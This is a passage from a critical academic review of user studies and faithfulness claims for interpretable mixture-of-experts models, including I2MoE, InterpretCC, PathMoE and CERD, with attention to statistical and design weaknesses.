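Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and note that researchers often confuse the two. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

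Some researchers argue against using people's opinions of explanations to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need an explanation. A user study can establish other things, such as whether people understand an explanation or find it useful, but the results depend on who takes part. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), plausibility varies with the user's knowledge and biases, so a pathologist might reject an explanation that convinces a patient.

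*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility in explanations that language models wrote. However, GPT-4o, not people, judged plausibility, and the sample was small.

### Ratings of film explanations

Xin and colleagues tested whether people find I2MoE's weights reasonable. Fifteen participants, whom they do not describe, each saw 20 films and rated the weights the model had given its experts. Of the 300 ratings, 19.4% were "completely makes sense", 51.0% "mostly makes sense", 19.7% neutral, 9.0% "makes little sense" and 0.7% "makes no sense at all". Because 70.4% of the ratings were positive, Xin and colleagues conclude that people broadly view the weights as reasonable and interpretable.

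The 70.4% is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison condition. Participants might have been almost as positive about weights taken from a different film, or about the right weights with the experts' names swapped. Including such false explanations would show how much the approval depended on the model's actual weights.

The effective sample size is also smaller than 300 ratings, because some people give higher ratings than others. If the ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 ratings would provide only as much information as about 62 independent ones, and the margin would be about 11 points.

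Participants could judge whether the weights suited the film, but not whether they matched the model's computation. Different weights can suit the same film. If the poster and the plot both suggest animation, a high weight would seem reasonable for either the poster's expert or the redundancy expert, so people can approve of weights that misdescribe what the model did. Kim and colleagues could recognise misplaced weights in their synthetic test only because they knew the right answer in advance.

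People may also accept an explanation more readily when the prediction is correct. Xin and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 films the model classified correctly.

### Teachers' ratings of student predictions

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, ran a larger study that compared four kinds of explanation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes it as the first known user perception study of models designed to be interpretable. The models in the study predict whether a student will pass an online course from records of the student's activity, so they don't combine different modalities. They provide the explanations as follows:

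- **Group routing** is a mixture of experts. Each expert receives one named group of features, such as those for effort or proactivity, and a gating network chooses which experts run. The explanation names the chosen groups.
- **Feature gating** selects single features and passes them to one prediction network, without experts.
- **NAM** has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs.
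- **SENN** learns its own concepts, which have no names.

Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers online and asked them to imagine helping with a master's course in signal processing that only 23% of students pass. The teachers saw predictions for four randomly chosen students, three of whom had failed, but didn't learn the true outcomes. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The last row is an average weighted by how important the teachers considered each criterion.

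| Criterion | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps with giving the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Detailed enough | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| No unnecessary detail | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
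| Weighted average | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Swamy and colleagues report that participants preferred InterpretCC, their name for both gating designs, on four of the five criteria. But feature gating, which has no experts, came first on three of those. Group routing came first only for avoiding unnecessary detail, where its average was just 0.03 above SENN's. The study is therefore weak evidence that people benefit from explanations in terms of experts.

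Presentation may explain some of the differences. SENN's explanation showed the importance of all 180 inputs under headings such as "Concept 3", while group routing's named and defined each group. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rework the SENN and NAM explanations considerably and that these presentation choices may have affected the ratings. For group routing, they plotted the average of each group's features over time, but the expert receives the individual features, so the teachers were partly rating a graph made for display.

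Swamy and colleagues also say that InterpretCC's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful, because the model predicts only from the selected features or groups. In group routing, each expert receives only its own group, but the gating network receives all the features. If the gating network chooses the proactivity expert for students who spend little time online and the effort expert for everyone else, time online influences the prediction even when the explanation mentions only proactivity. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers should test claims of built-in interpretability as they would any other claim.

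Swamy and colleagues separately tested the explanations on synthetic data, where they knew which features determined each label. Group routing's explanations matched those features with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for SENN's concepts. Yet the teachers rated SENN higher on trust and having enough detail. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different data. The synthetic test also checked explanations against the features that determined the label, which may differ from the ones the model used.

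### Four corrected tumour diagnoses

*PathMoE* (Yu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies I2MoE's design to brain tumours in patients up to 29 years old. The model receives images of stained tissue slides, the microscopic description from the pathology report, and a graph that links each cell nucleus to its five nearest neighbours. It has one expert for each input, one for synergy and one for redundancy. As in I2MoE, every expert receives all the inputs.

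The model sorts tumours into four classes. Its average F1 score across the classes was 0.762 with slides alone, 0.763 with slides and reports, 0.691 with slides and graphs, and 0.799 with all three. Adding graphs to slides and reports raised the score by 0.036, and about two thirds of that gain came from ependymoma, where the F1 score rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The average share of ependymomas found over ten rounds of testing changed only in steps of 0.1, which suggests that each round had about one case. Much of the gain may therefore come from a single tumour.

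To show how the weights explain predictions, Yu and colleagues present four cases that a slide-only model got wrong and PathMoE got right. They list the weights of three experts. The last column is derived from these, since all five weights add up to one.

| Correct class | Slide-only answer | Slide | Report | Graph | Synergy and redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade | Non-glial | 0.232 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.428 |
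| Non-glial | High-grade | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.403 |
| Non-glial | Low-grade | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.210 | 0.403 |
| Low-grade | High-grade | 0.233 | 0.181 | 0.144 | 0.442 |

Yu and colleagues take the graph expert's weights as a sign that the arrangement of cells played a meaningful role in correcting the errors, and they don't credit any correction to synergy or redundancy. But most of the listed weights are close to 0.2, the value each expert would have if all were weighted equally. The slide expert has the largest of the three listed weights in every case, although the slide-only model was wrong each time. In the last case, the graph expert has the smallest. A more direct test would be to remove the graph from each case and check whether the wrong diagnosis returns.

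A neuropathologist reviewed four cases that the model had diagnosed correctly and gave a short reason for each diagnosis. For the last one, the reasons included calcifications, a mild increase in the density of nuclei, and the absence of the dividing cells and dead tissue typical of high-grade tumours. Yu and colleagues note that the review emphasised spatial and architectural features, which fit the graph, but those features are also visible on the slide, so they fit the slide expert too. The neuropathologist explained why each diagnosis was right, not how the model reached it. Yu and colleagues report no ratings of the weights, and the review included no mistakes, so it can't show whether the weights would alert a doctor to one.

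### Diagnosis with a missing modality

Patients often lack some test results, and a model that fills the gaps may end up relying on its own estimates. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, developed a model that shows how much of a prediction comes from measured data and how much from generated data. It works in four steps:

1. For each missing modality, a generator estimates its vectors from the patient's other data.
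2. The model adds a marker to every vector that records whether it is measured or generated, then combines the modalities with attention and a mixture-of-experts layer.
3. Separate branches make their own predictions: one from all modalities, one from each single modality and one from each pair. Four modalities give 11 branches.
4. The final probability is a weighted sum of the branches' predictions.

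The weight of branch $b$ is proportional to

$$q_b\,\kappa_b\,e^{\beta_b}$$

where $q_b$ is the reliability of its inputs, $\kappa_b$ is high when the branch clearly favours one class, and $\beta_b$ is learned. To explain a prediction, the model divides each branch's contribution equally among the modalities that the branch uses. Suppose a scan branch contributes 0.5 to the probability of Alzheimer's disease, a genetics branch 0.1 and a branch for the pair 0.2. The scan gets 0.6 of the total of 0.8, or 75%, and genetics gets 25%.

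These percentages may be misleading even though they add up correctly. If the pair's branch relied entirely on the scan, the scan's share should be 0.7 instead of 0.6. Attention also mixes the modalities before the branches run, so even the genetics branch may use information from the scan.

Wan and colleagues tested the percentages on Alzheimer's disease and on the severity of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). When they hid a patient's genetic data in the Alzheimer's test and let the model generate a replacement, the contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. They take such drops to confirm that the model relies less on generated data. However, the design itself partly causes the drops, because it always assigns measured data a reliability of 1 and generated data a lower value.

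Wan and colleagues also calculated how important each modality was to two separately trained classifiers. For both, as for CERD, brain scans mattered most for Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment mattered most for ADHD. This suggests that CERD's averages reflect which data are informative, but it can't show whether CERD's explanation for a particular patient is faithful. The researchers report no test with clinicians, which could measure whether the explanations help doctors decide when to order the missing examination.

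### Better decisions and better detection of errors

None of these four studies measured whether explanations helped people make better decisions or notice the model's errors. The teachers' study came closest, since participants saw predictions without knowing the outcomes. But they rated whether each explanation would help them judge the model and did not have to identify wrong predictions. A direct test would include some incorrect predictions and compare how often people catch them when given the real explanation, a false one or none.

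Even success on that test would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

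*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a test of whether people can use an explanation to predict what a model will do, which links their judgements more closely to the model's behaviour. For I2MoE, participants could see the expert weights for a film and predict whether the model would assign a different genre if the film had a different poster. The researchers would then run the model to check. A second group would have to make the same predictions without the weights, because people might guess correctly from the film alone.
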